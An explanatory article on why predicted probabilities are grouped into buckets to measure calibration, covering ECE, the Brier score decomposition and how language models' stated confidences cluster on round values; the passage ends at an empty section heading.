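# Why predicted probabilities are grouped into buckets to measure calibration

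## Why one predicted probability cannot be checked on its own

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. The forecaster may be a weather service, a pundit or a language model, which is a program that produces text and can also estimate how likely an event is or how likely its own answer is to be right. If it rains on about 40 percent of the days that a forecaster gave a 40 percent chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at 40 percent. Richardson and Pospisil use this example in *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*. They take it from the forecaster Nate Silver, who considers calibration arguably the most important test of a forecast.

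Evaluators usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into ranges of probability, such as 15 to 20 percent, and comparing the average prediction in each range with the share of those events that happened. Each range is called a bucket or, in most of the literature, a "bin". *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) traces this grouping to works of 1962 and 1963. Grouping discards small differences between predictions, such as the difference between 17.12 and 17.19 percent. Evaluators accept this loss because a single probability and its outcome contain almost no information about calibration.

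### What the definition demands

Write f for the predicted probability and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f = p) = p

for every value p that the forecaster uses. The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the chance of the event among all the cases in which the forecaster says p. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate this with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should turn out correct. Their "event" is that a classifier has picked the right label, and the same definition covers a language model's confidence in its own answer.

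Calibration is defined over groups of cases. A forecaster who gives many events a 17 percent probability is calibrated on them if 17 percent happen, even if some were nearly certain and others nearly impossible. Checking this requires the outcomes of many events that were given the same probability, so one event is not enough. Weather forecasters who chose from a short fixed scale produced such groups without trying, because they used the same few numbers day after day. A forecaster who can use four decimal places may never repeat a probability often enough to form such a group.

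### One outcome per value

Suppose a model predicts probabilities of 0.1712, 0.1713 and 0.1719, each once. The observed frequency for each is the number of events divided by the number of predictions, which can only be 0/1 or 1/1, so it differs from the prediction by about 17 or 83 percentage points. If none of the three events happens, the gaps average 17.1 points. The chance of this is 57 percent if the model is calibrated and the events are independent. If only the event predicted at 0.1713 happens, the gaps average 39.1 points. Neither average helps determine whether the model is calibrated.

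The average gap that a perfect forecaster should expect is easy to work out. Under perfect calibration, as *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) sets out, each outcome is a single random draw that comes up 1 with probability p. With probability p, then, the event happens and the gap is 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the gap is p. The expected gap is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

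At p = 0.175 this comes to 0.289. For predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is one third, so a forecaster with no calibration error would score about 0.333 on a scale where zero is perfect. Collecting more data does not help if every new prediction has a new value, because even ten thousand predictions would only bring the average closer to one third.

A bad forecaster can even beat a good one when they are judged by the gap between the predicted probability and a single outcome. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes an event with a true chance of 0.6, one forecaster who says 0.6 and another who says 1. The paper uses this example to criticise plain accuracy, which scores the two equally. The single-outcome gap favours the overconfident forecaster, whose expected gap is 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the forecaster who is exactly right.

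The observed frequency for a predicted probability is undefined only when the model never issued that value. If it never issued 0.1714, for example, the frequency for 0.1714 is 0/0. If it issued 0.1712 once, the frequency for 0.1712 is defined, but it can only be 0 or 1, so it is useless for checking the prediction. The conditional probability P(Y = 1 | f = 0.1712) is different from an observed frequency. It depends on the forecaster and the world rather than on the sample, so it exists whether or not anyone has the data to estimate it.

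On a continuous scale, the chance that a prediction equals exactly 0.1712 is zero, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes the definition of calibration as conditioning on a "null event". The usual formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it would also give 0/0. Mathematicians avoid this by defining the whole function from predictions to chances at once, which determines it except on sets of predictions that have probability zero. That is why Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, require the calibration condition to hold "almost surely" and not at every point. Although the function exists, a sample with one outcome at each point contains far too little data to estimate its value at any of them.

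Buckets and smoothing methods both estimate calibration error by using outcomes from neighbouring predictions, and buckets are the simplest way to do this. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists smoothing methods that do not cut the probability scale into steps. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* is therefore slightly too strong in concluding that nobody can estimate the error "without quantization", meaning without such cuts.

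### Pooling predictions in a bucket

Suppose a model makes 40 different predictions, all between 15 and 20 percent, with a mean of 17.4 percent. If the model is calibrated, about seven of the 40 events should happen on average. Nine happen, so the observed frequency is 22.5 percent. The predictions were on average 5.1 percentage points too low, but with only 40 predictions, chance alone typically moves the frequency by about 6 points.

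Each of the 40 outcomes is still 0 or 1, but grouping them changes the quantity being tested. As Guo and colleagues note, the observed frequency in a bucket is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the chance of the event given that the prediction lies somewhere in that bucket, not given a prediction of exactly 0.1712. Unbiased means the estimate is right on average, and consistent means it approaches the true value as predictions accumulate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* states that, for squared gaps, a forecaster's bucketed error equals the exact error of a cruder forecaster who replaces every prediction in the bucket with one average value. In the example, the evaluator has in effect tested a model that predicted 17.4 percent all forty times.

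The comparison uses the mean of the predictions, 17.4 percent, rather than the midpoint of the range, 17.5 percent. The choice hardly matters here, but if the predictions had clustered near 15.5 percent, using the midpoint would have introduced a spurious error of about two percentage points.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, has language models forecast real events from a prediction market. They observe that exactly the same predicted probability rarely recurs, so they cannot compute how often events happen at each value. They group the predictions into ten buckets instead.

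Someone has to decide where the boundaries go, and there are two common rules. Equal-width buckets all span the same range of probability. With twenty of them each covers five points, and 15 to 20 percent is the fourth. Guo and colleagues leave each interval open on the left and close it on the right, so a prediction of exactly 15 percent belongs to the bucket below and one of exactly 20 percent belongs to this one. (Read literally, their rule has no place for a prediction of exactly 0, and an evaluator whose model issues zeros must close the lowest bucket on both sides.)

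Equal-count buckets all hold the same number of predictions. They are also called "equal-mass", "uniform-mass" or quantile bins, since their boundaries lie at the quantiles of the predictions, as *CalArena* (2026) describes. With 400 predictions and ten buckets, an evaluator sorts the predictions from lowest to highest and cuts after every fortieth.

Equal-width buckets have the same boundaries for every model, which makes diagrams easy to compare, but one bucket may hold three predictions and the next three hundred. Equal-count buckets each hold the same number of predictions, but their widths vary and their boundaries change from model to model. If a model makes most of its predictions near zero, it will have several very narrow buckets there and perhaps only one across the whole middle of the scale.

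*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* credits the equal-count rule to Zadrozny and Elkan in 2001, who used it both to measure and to correct forecasts. The correction, which Guo and colleagues call histogram binning, replaces each new prediction with the observed frequency of its bucket. A later forecast of 17.12 percent from the model in the example would become 22.5 percent. Measuring and correcting are separate operations that use the same buckets, and "binning" can refer to either, so it helps to check which one a paper is describing.

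### The reliability diagram and the ECE

A reliability diagram plots each bucket's mean prediction on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. The example bucket appears as a point at (17.4, 22.5). A diagonal line marks where the two values are equal. Predictions were too low in buckets above the diagonal and too high in buckets below it. Some diagrams use bars instead of points. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) uses "reliability diagram" only for the version with bars and calls the version with points a "reliability plot".

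Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bucket holds, so a point based on three predictions looks as reliable as one based on three hundred. Yang and colleagues add a histogram that shows these counts. It helps when they compare the best calibrated of their 23 models, OpenAI's o3, with the worst. The two are similar in the middle of the scale but differ in the buckets from 0 to 10 and from 90 to 100 percent, where o3 was almost always right. The histogram shows that both models made many of their forecasts in those two buckets.

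To get a single number, evaluators average the gaps and weight each bucket by its share of the predictions. This is the usual estimate of the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |oₖ − pₖ|

Here n is the total number of predictions, nₖ is the number in bucket k, oₖ is the observed frequency in that bucket, and pₖ is its mean prediction. If the 40 predictions in the example come from a set of 400, their bucket adds 40/400 × 0.051 = 0.0051 to the total. Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bucket, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

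Hanada and Futami define the expected calibration error (ECE) without buckets, as the average gap between each prediction and the real chance of the event given exactly that prediction. The formula above only estimates this true calibration error, but most papers call both of them ECE. If an evaluator narrows the buckets until each holds one prediction, the formula again gives the average gap between each prediction and its single outcome, which is one third for a perfect forecaster whose predictions are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

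### The Brier score and its three parts

There is an older measure that needs no buckets. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the United States Weather Bureau at a time when, by his account, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

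BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A prediction of 0.175 scores 0.681 if the event happens and 0.031 if it does not. (Brier's original version sums over both possible outcomes, so it gives twice these values for a yes-or-no event.) The score compares each prediction with its own outcome, so it doesn't matter whether the forecaster has used that probability before.

Squaring the single-outcome gap also removes the incentive to misstate the probability. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score of a prediction p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. In the example with a true chance of 0.6, the forecaster who says 0.6 now expects a score of 0.24, and the one who says 1 expects 0.40. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that among penalties that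 are a power of the difference, only the square is proper.

The leftover term, q(1 − q), depends on how predictable the events are, and it remains in even a perfect forecaster's expected score. A calibrated forecaster who always says about 17.5 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.144. That score is consistent with good calibration on hard questions or poor calibration on easy ones, so it does not isolate calibration.

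The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard remedy in 1973. Group the n predictions by value, let oₖ be the observed frequency in group k and ō the frequency over all predictions. Then

BS = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration. It is the average squared distance of the points in the reliability diagram from the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of predictions. Zero is best, so the name is misleading. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies of the groups differ from the overall frequency. The formula subtracts it, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen and "has nothing to do with forecast quality", as Zhu and Ebert write in a guide to checking weather forecasts.

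Two pairs of forecasters show how the parts of a score can differ. Richardson and Pospisil consider a spam filter that gives every email a 10 percent chance of being spam when 10 percent of emails are spam, which makes it calibrated but worthless. A filter that gives 1 percent for known senders and 40 percent for unknown ones can be just as well calibrated and is far more useful. Yang and colleagues take two events with true chances of 90 and 10 percent. One forecaster predicts 100 and 0 percent, and the other predicts 50 percent for both. The table gives the parts of each score over many repetitions. It assumes that three in thirteen emails come from unknown senders, which keeps the overall share of spam at 10 percent.

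| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every email | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1% for known senders, 40% for unknown | 0 | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| 100% and 0% for the two events | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 50% for both events | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second pair, the forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but has a much worse Brier score than the other. Zhu and Ebert add that a statistician with past forecasts and outcomes can correct poor reliability afterwards but cannot create resolution, which depends on the forecaster's ability to tell the cases apart.

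Reliability and the ECE both measure miscalibration, but reliability squares each gap and the ECE does not. For the forecaster who says 100 and 0 percent, reliability is 0.01 and the ECE is 0.1, although Yang and colleagues equate the two measures in a footnote. The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score when all the predictions in a bucket are identical. If a bucket holds 40 different predictions, the spread among them leaves a remainder.

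The term "resolution" can also mislead, because in everyday use it suggests how fine a picture is. Here it is a property of the forecasts, while the fineness of the buckets, called their detail, is a property of the evaluator's method. If an evaluator cuts the scale into a hundred buckets and events happen equally often in all of them, the detail is high but the resolution is zero. The 1-and-40-percent spam filter has resolution with only two groups. However, splitting a bucket never lowers the measured resolution and usually raises it, if only because small groups differ by chance.

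Murphy's formula breaks down much as the direct check did when all predictions are distinct, a case that Prati and Johari work through. Every observed frequency is then 0 or 1, so reliability equals the entire Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty. The calibrated forecaster at about 17.5 percent should have a reliability term of zero, but would get an expected 0.144. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty gives the score that the forecaster could reach after a perfect correction. Here the result is zero, as if every forecast could be turned into a certainty. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds a milder form of this bias in finite samples generally, where the split makes the score that correction could achieve look better than it is. Prati and Johari note, however, that a continuous scale does not by itself make all predictions distinct. A forecaster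 who can use any decimal may still repeat the same few numbers.

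## How often language models repeat a probability

How often a language model repeats a predicted probability depends heavily on how an evaluator obtains it. The evaluator can read the probability from the model's output layer, ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to write a number. Probabilities from the output layer almost never repeat, but written numbers repeat so often that an evaluator can check many of them without buckets.

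In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, label film reviews, questions and shopping searches in four datasets of 872 to 8,604 items. For each method of estimating the model's confidence, they measured what share of the confidence values fell on the five most common ones. They also ran most of the methods on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

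| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-32B, share on five commonest values | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0% | – |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 1% | – |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 45% | 42% |
| One stated confidence | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement among four answers | 100% | 100% |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each piece it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, using all the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

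P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a language model is prompted to classify a film review as positive or negative, the probability it assigns to the token "positive" can serve as its confidence in that label. That probability depends on every word of the prompt, so two different reviews rarely yield exactly the same value.

Language models give different probabilities even for prompts that describe the same odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models on prompts such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. (They call a model calibrated if its token probabilities match the odds in the prompt, not if its predictions match outcomes.) They varied the numbers, the colours and the order of the colours over 165,000 prompts. The token probabilities shifted with the names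 of the colours and with which colour came first, often by enough to override the numbers. GPT-4o mini tended to give a higher probability to the first colour, and Llama-3.1-8B to the second.

Token probabilities can also cluster without repeating. In the marble example, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent when the correct value was 50.2 percent, and Lovering and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally put too much probability on one option. Rounding such values to two decimals can create a large group at exactly 1.00, even though the original values differ.

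Token probabilities therefore fit the premise that values rarely repeat, but they are not always available. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get them for Claude because the service they used to access the model does not return them.

### Agreement among repeated answers

An evaluator can instead ask the same question k times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If the confidence is the share of "yes" answers, it can take only the k + 1 values 0/k, 1/k and so on up to k/k. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four answers and used the share that gave the most common label. That share cannot be zero, so it must be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and with two labels it must be at least 0.5. The five most common values in the table therefore cover every prediction.

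On the largest dataset, 8,604 predictions took at most four values, an average of more than 2,000 per value, so calibration can be checked at each value without buckets. With 100 answers per question, there could be up to 101 values. The smallest dataset has only 872 items, so each of 101 values would have fewer than nine predictions if they were spread evenly. Whether agreement rates need to be grouped into buckets therefore depends on how k, the number of answers per question, compares with the number of questions.

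Agreement among three in four answers is only a rough estimate of how often the model would give that answer if asked a thousand times. Calibration can still be checked, because it concerns the number that the evaluator reports.

### Stated confidence

When a model writes its confidence as a number, it mostly uses a few round values, as human forecasters do. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98 percent) on a dataset of 872 film reviews, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95 percent. It never used more than 12 values on any of the four datasets they tested. A cluster of predictions at one value is called a heap.

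Small models can repeat nearly the same probability so often that it carries almost no information. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated 95 or more for 91.7 percent of their answers, and two of them never went below 50. With so many answers near one value, an evaluator can measure calibration there very precisely, but the result is little more than a comparison of the model's accuracy with a constant. Cacioli used a single short prompt and always took the most probable output, and notes that larger models or richer prompts may do better.

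Training a model to be better calibrated does not necessarily stop it from repeating a few probabilities. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three open models and found that fewer than 5 percent of the stated confidences were below 0.5. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that subtracts the squared difference between confidence and correctness. Its bucketed calibration error fell, but it still used few distinct values and got no better at giving right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones.

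A short derivation explains why a model can keep repeating a few probabilities during training. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence value i, uᵢ the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. The training signal for value i is then πᵢ(uᵢ − J). If the model states 0.3 once in a thousand answers, the signal for 0.3 is multiplied by 0.001, even if 0.3 would be exactly right. The derivation simplifies by treating the model as picking a confidence value from a list, but it matches what happened in training.

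### Thirteen confidence scales

Dai and Wang (2026) made the most detailed study of these repeated values in *Beyond 0–100*, where they varied the scale on which models state their confidence. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. The models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA (a test for common misconceptions). The prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence, and defined the bottom of the scale as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty.

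On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of each model's answers, averaged over the three datasets. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available integers. The table gives results only for MMLU.

| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers | Right at that value | Three commonest values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 40.8% | 89% | 83.2% | 23 |
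| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 33.9% | 83% | 76.5% | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 49.5% | 87% | 87.2% | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 37.2% | 80% | 80.1% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 66.1% | 83% | 91.5% | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 53.4% | 75% | 89.5% | 16 |

The column of accuracies already provides a check of calibration without buckets. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of exactly 95 for 408 of its 1,000 answers. A calibrated model would get about 388 of those right, and chance typically moves that count by about 4. GPT-5.2 got about 363 right, so it was clearly overconfident at 95. The other five models were also overconfident at their most common confidence values, by 7 to 25 percentage points.

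Of the remaining twelve scales, four also start at zero but end at 5, 10, 20 or 50. Three end at 100 but start at 20, 40 or 60. The other five have awkward limits: 0–73, 14–86, 7–79, 3–38 and 0–97.

Scales with unusual endpoints reduced the clustering on multiples of five but did not eliminate it. On the 0–73 scale, multiples of five are 15 of the 74 integers, or about 20 percent, but they made up 71 to 83 percent of each model's answers. On the 3–38 scale, they still made up 58 to 68 percent, and 9 to 21 percent of answers fell well outside the permitted range. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, from 0 to 1 also made little difference. GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five for 88 percent of its MMLU answers on the 0–100 scale.

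Dai and Wang attribute the preference for round numbers to how often such numbers occur in training text. As evidence, they show that multiples of five received over 90 percent of the probability that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B assigned to their most likely tokens. That result is nearly inevitable when the model always writes its most probable token, and it doesn't show where the preference came from. Lovering and colleagues give more direct evidence, having found that numbers ending in 5 appear more often than numbers ending in 7 in a large collection of training text.

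The choice of scale also affected how informative the stated confidence was. Dai and Wang measured how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the model's skill at the task, with 1 meaning that nothing was lost. The average across seven models, one of them added for this comparison, was 0.82 on the 0–20 scale, 0.76 on 0–100 and 0.70 on 0–5. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered every model's score, because the answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

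### A bucket edge next to a heap

Heaps of repeated probabilities make the ECE sensitive to the number of buckets. Dai and Wang write that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU varied by up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 equal-width buckets. But in one of their tables it rises from 0.082 with 10 buckets to 0.102 with 20, an increase of about 24 percent, and another table gives the 10-bucket value as 0.07. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The ECE cannot fall, though, because going from 10 to 20 equal-width buckets splits each bucket in two, and splitting a bucket can only raise the ECE or leave it unchanged.

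The position of one bucket boundary can affect the ECE considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives 400 of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 95 percent and gets 356 of them right, and gives another 200 a confidence of 98 percent and gets 199 right. With ten buckets, both groups fall between 90 and 100 percent. That bucket's mean prediction is 96 percent and its observed frequency is 92.5 percent, so it adds 0.6 × 0.035 = 0.021 to the ECE. The slight underconfidence at 98 percent has offset part of the overconfidence at 95 percent.

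With twenty buckets, there is a new boundary at exactly 95 percent. Under the rule Guo and colleagues use, a prediction on a boundary belongs to the bucket below, so the two heaps separate. They now contribute 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.027, or 29 percent more than before, although the model's answers are the same. If the evaluator's software instead assigns boundary values to the bucket above, the heaps stay together and the contribution stays at 0.021.

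Multiples of 5 or 10 percent are especially poor bucket boundaries for stated confidence because language models often give exactly those values. An evaluator who needs fixed buckets can instead put boundaries at 92.5 and 97.5 percent, for example, so that predictions of 95 percent fall in the middle of a bucket.

Equal-count buckets have a different problem. Ten of them would each hold 100 of GPT-5.2's MMLU answers, but 408 of those answers have the same predicted probability. The evaluator must either split those 408 arbitrarily among several buckets or accept one oversized bucket. Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.051 with ten equal-count buckets and 0.082 with ten equal-width ones. The difference was much smaller on the 0–20 scale, where the ECEs were 0.048 and 0.054.

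The 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE with 10, 15 and 20 buckets for both models tested this way, so the preference for it does not depend on one bucket count. Twenty equal-width buckets give nearly every value on the scale its own bucket, so GPT-5.2's ECE with 20 buckets, 0.058, is close to what checking each value separately would give.

### GPT-4 on Manifold in 2023

In an early test of forecasting in 2023, GPT-4 estimated probabilities between 0 and 1 for 5,000 questions from Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. All the questions had resolved after the stated end of the model's training data. GPT-4 was overconfident overall. Events it put at 20 percent happened 35 to 40 percent of the time, and events it put at 80 percent happened 60 to 75 percent of the time.

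The paper also plots a separate calibration curve for each of 16 topics, using 20 buckets per curve. This divides 5,000 predictions among 320 buckets, or about 16 per bucket, and the paper attributes the noise in the curves to these small counts. In a bucket of 16 predictions near 50 percent, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 12 percentage points.

The buckets that GPT-4 used most may have held more than the average of 16 predictions. Of the 24 predictions printed as examples, 23 were multiples of 10 percent and 11 were exactly 50 percent. If the rest were similar, roughly half the buckets for each topic were almost empty and the others held about 30 predictions on average. Merging the 20 buckets into 10 would then have done little to reduce the noise, which came mostly from dividing the predictions into 16 topics.

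### Averages and digit weights

Averaging several stated forecasts can produce values between the round numbers. If a model gives 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95 percent for the same event on five attempts, the mean is 91 percent. There are 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, but the mean of five such multiples can be any whole number in that range, which allows 101 values. The mean of four is a multiple of 1.25, which allows 81 values. The median of five is always one of the original round numbers.

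Averaging several answers makes repeated values less common but doesn't eliminate them, since four answers of 95 still average to 95. This is probably why the five most common values still made up 45 percent of Qwen3-32B's averaged confidences in the counts by Merdjanovska and colleagues, down from 92 percent of its individual confidences.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches the news and forecasts events using an average of this kind. The system took three forecasts from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further, then combined them with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. If all six forecasts are multiples of 5% and the trimming removes the highest and the lowest, the average of the remaining four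 is a multiple of 1.25%. The researchers checked the combined forecasts with calibration curves, which require some pooling when the values are spread this thinly.

Merdjanovska and colleagues go further by combining stated confidence with token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each place. Their method takes the expected value:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

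If the model's probabilities for the tens digit are 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and its probabilities for the units digit are 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0, the result is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5 percent. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they are not. The paper uses this approximation because the tens digit mostly determines the result.

Weighting made repeated values much rarer. The number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630 on the 872 film reviews and reached 2,227 on the 8,604 shopping searches, or fewer than four predictions per value. The average ECE only fell from 0.235 to 0.234, so the extra digits did not make the model better calibrated, but they were useful for choosing a cut-off. To reach 98 percent accuracy on the film reviews, a user relying on plain stated confidence would have to discard 39.7 percent of the answers, because the next lower cut-off, which discards 23.6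 percent, fell just short. With the weighted values, discarding 28.1 percent was enough.

### Which outputs need buckets

Token probabilities and digit-weighted confidences need buckets or some other form of pooling. Averages of stated forecasts usually need it too, unless the evaluator has thousands of them. Pooling isn't needed for agreement rates from a handful of samples or for confidence values that a model states very often.

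Three hundred predictions of exactly 0.95 form the kind of group that the definition of calibration requires, so the evaluator does not have to choose bucket widths or boundaries. If the model is calibrated, about 285 of the events should happen. Chance typically moves the count by about 4, so a count of 267 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Because every prediction in the group has the same value, predictions that are too high at one value cannot offset predictions that are too low at another.

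However, the 300 predictions must be about separate events. Halawi and colleagues had their system forecast each question on up to five dates, so several forecasts could share one outcome. Five forecasts of 0.95 for the same election are either all right or all wrong, so they provide little more evidence about calibration than one forecast would.

Most sets of stated confidences need both approaches. The three most common values account for 832 of GPT-5.2's 1,000 MMLU answers, and an evaluator can check each of those values directly. The other 20 values are spread over the remaining 168 answers, about eight each, which is too few to check each value separately.

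## How bucket width trades detail against noise

When predicted probabilities rarely repeat, an evaluator must choose a bucket width. A narrow bucket holds few predictions, so chance can change its observed frequency a lot. A wide bucket holds more, but some of its predictions may be too high and others too low, and these errors offset each other. An evaluator can calculate the size of both effects and derive a rule for how many buckets a given amount of data can support.

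### Sampling noise in one bucket

Let q be the real chance of the event for the predictions in a bucket. Each outcome Y is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q − q², or q(1 − q). The variances of n independent outcomes add up to nq(1 − q). Dividing the number of events by n to get a frequency divides the variance by n², which leaves q(1 − q)/n. The square root is the standard deviation, the amount by which chance typically moves the observed frequency:

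sampling noise = √(q(1 − q)/n)

The evaluator does not know q, but can test whether a model is calibrated by assuming that q equals the predicted probability. For the 40 predictions between 15 and 20 percent in the running example, p = 0.175 gives noise of 6.0 percentage points, which is more than the measured gap of 5.1 points. A calibrated model would show a gap of at least 5.1 points about 40 percent of the time, so observing nine events when seven were expected is not evidence of miscalibration.

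Because n is under a square root, halving the noise takes four times as many predictions. The table applies this to 1,000 predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1. It uses p = 0.175 throughout, so only the number of predictions per bucket changes.

| Buckets | Width | Predictions per bucket | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 10 | 12.0 points |
| 20 | 5 points | 50 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 100 | 3.8 points |
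| 5 | 20 points | 200 | 2.7 points |

With 20 buckets, the noise is larger than the bucket's width. For a 95 percent margin of error of 3 percentage points, the bucket needs 1.96² × 0.1444 / 0.03², or about 616 predictions. Filling all 20 buckets this way would take more than 12,000 evenly spread predictions.

The noise also depends on where the bucket is on the probability scale. The observed frequency for forty predictions near 50 percent has noise of 7.9 points, compared with 3.4 points for forty predictions near 95 percent. Language models mostly state confidences near the top of the scale, so their observed frequencies there are less noisy than the table's figures would indicate.

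### Errors that cancel in a wide bucket

Suppose half the predictions in the bucket from 15 to 20 percent are close to 16 percent and the other half are close to 19 percent. Events in the first half happen 21 percent of the time, so those predictions are about 5 points too low. Events in the second half happen 14 percent of the time, so those predictions are about 5 points too high. The mean prediction and the overall frequency are both 17.5 percent, so the measured gap between them is zero, and collecting more data will not change that. Splitting the bucket at 17.5 percent would reveal both errors.

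It would be odd for events to become so much rarer as the prediction rises from 16 to 19 percent. In wider buckets, however, ordinary overconfidence is enough to make errors cancel. An overconfident forecaster's low probabilities are too low and the high ones are too high, so the error changes sign near the middle of the scale. If events predicted at 42 percent happen 47 percent of the time and events predicted at 58 percent happen 53 percent of the time, a bucket from 40 to 60 percent shows no error. Dividing the scale into five equal buckets creates that bucket, while dividing it into ten puts a boundary at 50 percent, which separates the two groups. GPT-4's forecasts on Manifold were overconfident in this way, so a single bucket for the whole scale would have hidden much of their error.

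With unlimited data, pooling can only lower the measured error. To prove this, write r(p) = P(Y = 1 | f = p) − p for the real gap at prediction p, and wₖ for the share of predictions in bucket k. The triangle inequality, |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|, implies that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Applying it within each bucket and adding up the buckets gives

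Σₖ wₖ |E[r(f) | f in bucket k]| ≤ Σₖ wₖ E[|r(f)| | f in bucket k]

The left side is the bucketed calibration error without sampling noise, and the right side is the true calibration error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves the same result for squared gaps and other powers.

Averaging within buckets leaves the average absolute gap unchanged when the gap keeps the same sign throughout each bucket. A forecaster who is 5 points too high everywhere gets an error of 5 points even with a single bucket. If the gaps are squared, however, averaging can understate the error even when the sign stays the same. If half a bucket is 2 points too high and the other half is 8 points too high, the mean gap is 5 and its square is 25, but the average squared gap is 34.

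The inequality also explains why splitting a bucket never lowers the ECE. But going from 10 to 15 equal-width buckets moves most of the boundaries instead of just adding new ones, so the ECE can fall.

Kumar and colleagues show how much error pooling can hide in the worst case. For any fixed set of buckets, they construct a forecaster with a bucketed error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. All its predictions are close to 50 percent. Within each bucket, events always happen for roughly the lower half of the predictions and never for the upper half, so every prediction is wrong by about 50 points, but the average prediction still matches the observed frequency.

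*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* gives a milder example, in which the real chance alternates between 20 points above the prediction and 20 points below it. With 25 such cycles across the range of predictions, the true mean squared gap is 0.04, but the value measured with five buckets is at most 0.008, however the buckets are chosen. No estimator can rule out such patterns without an assumption about how quickly the real chance varies.

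### Why sampling noise raises the ECE

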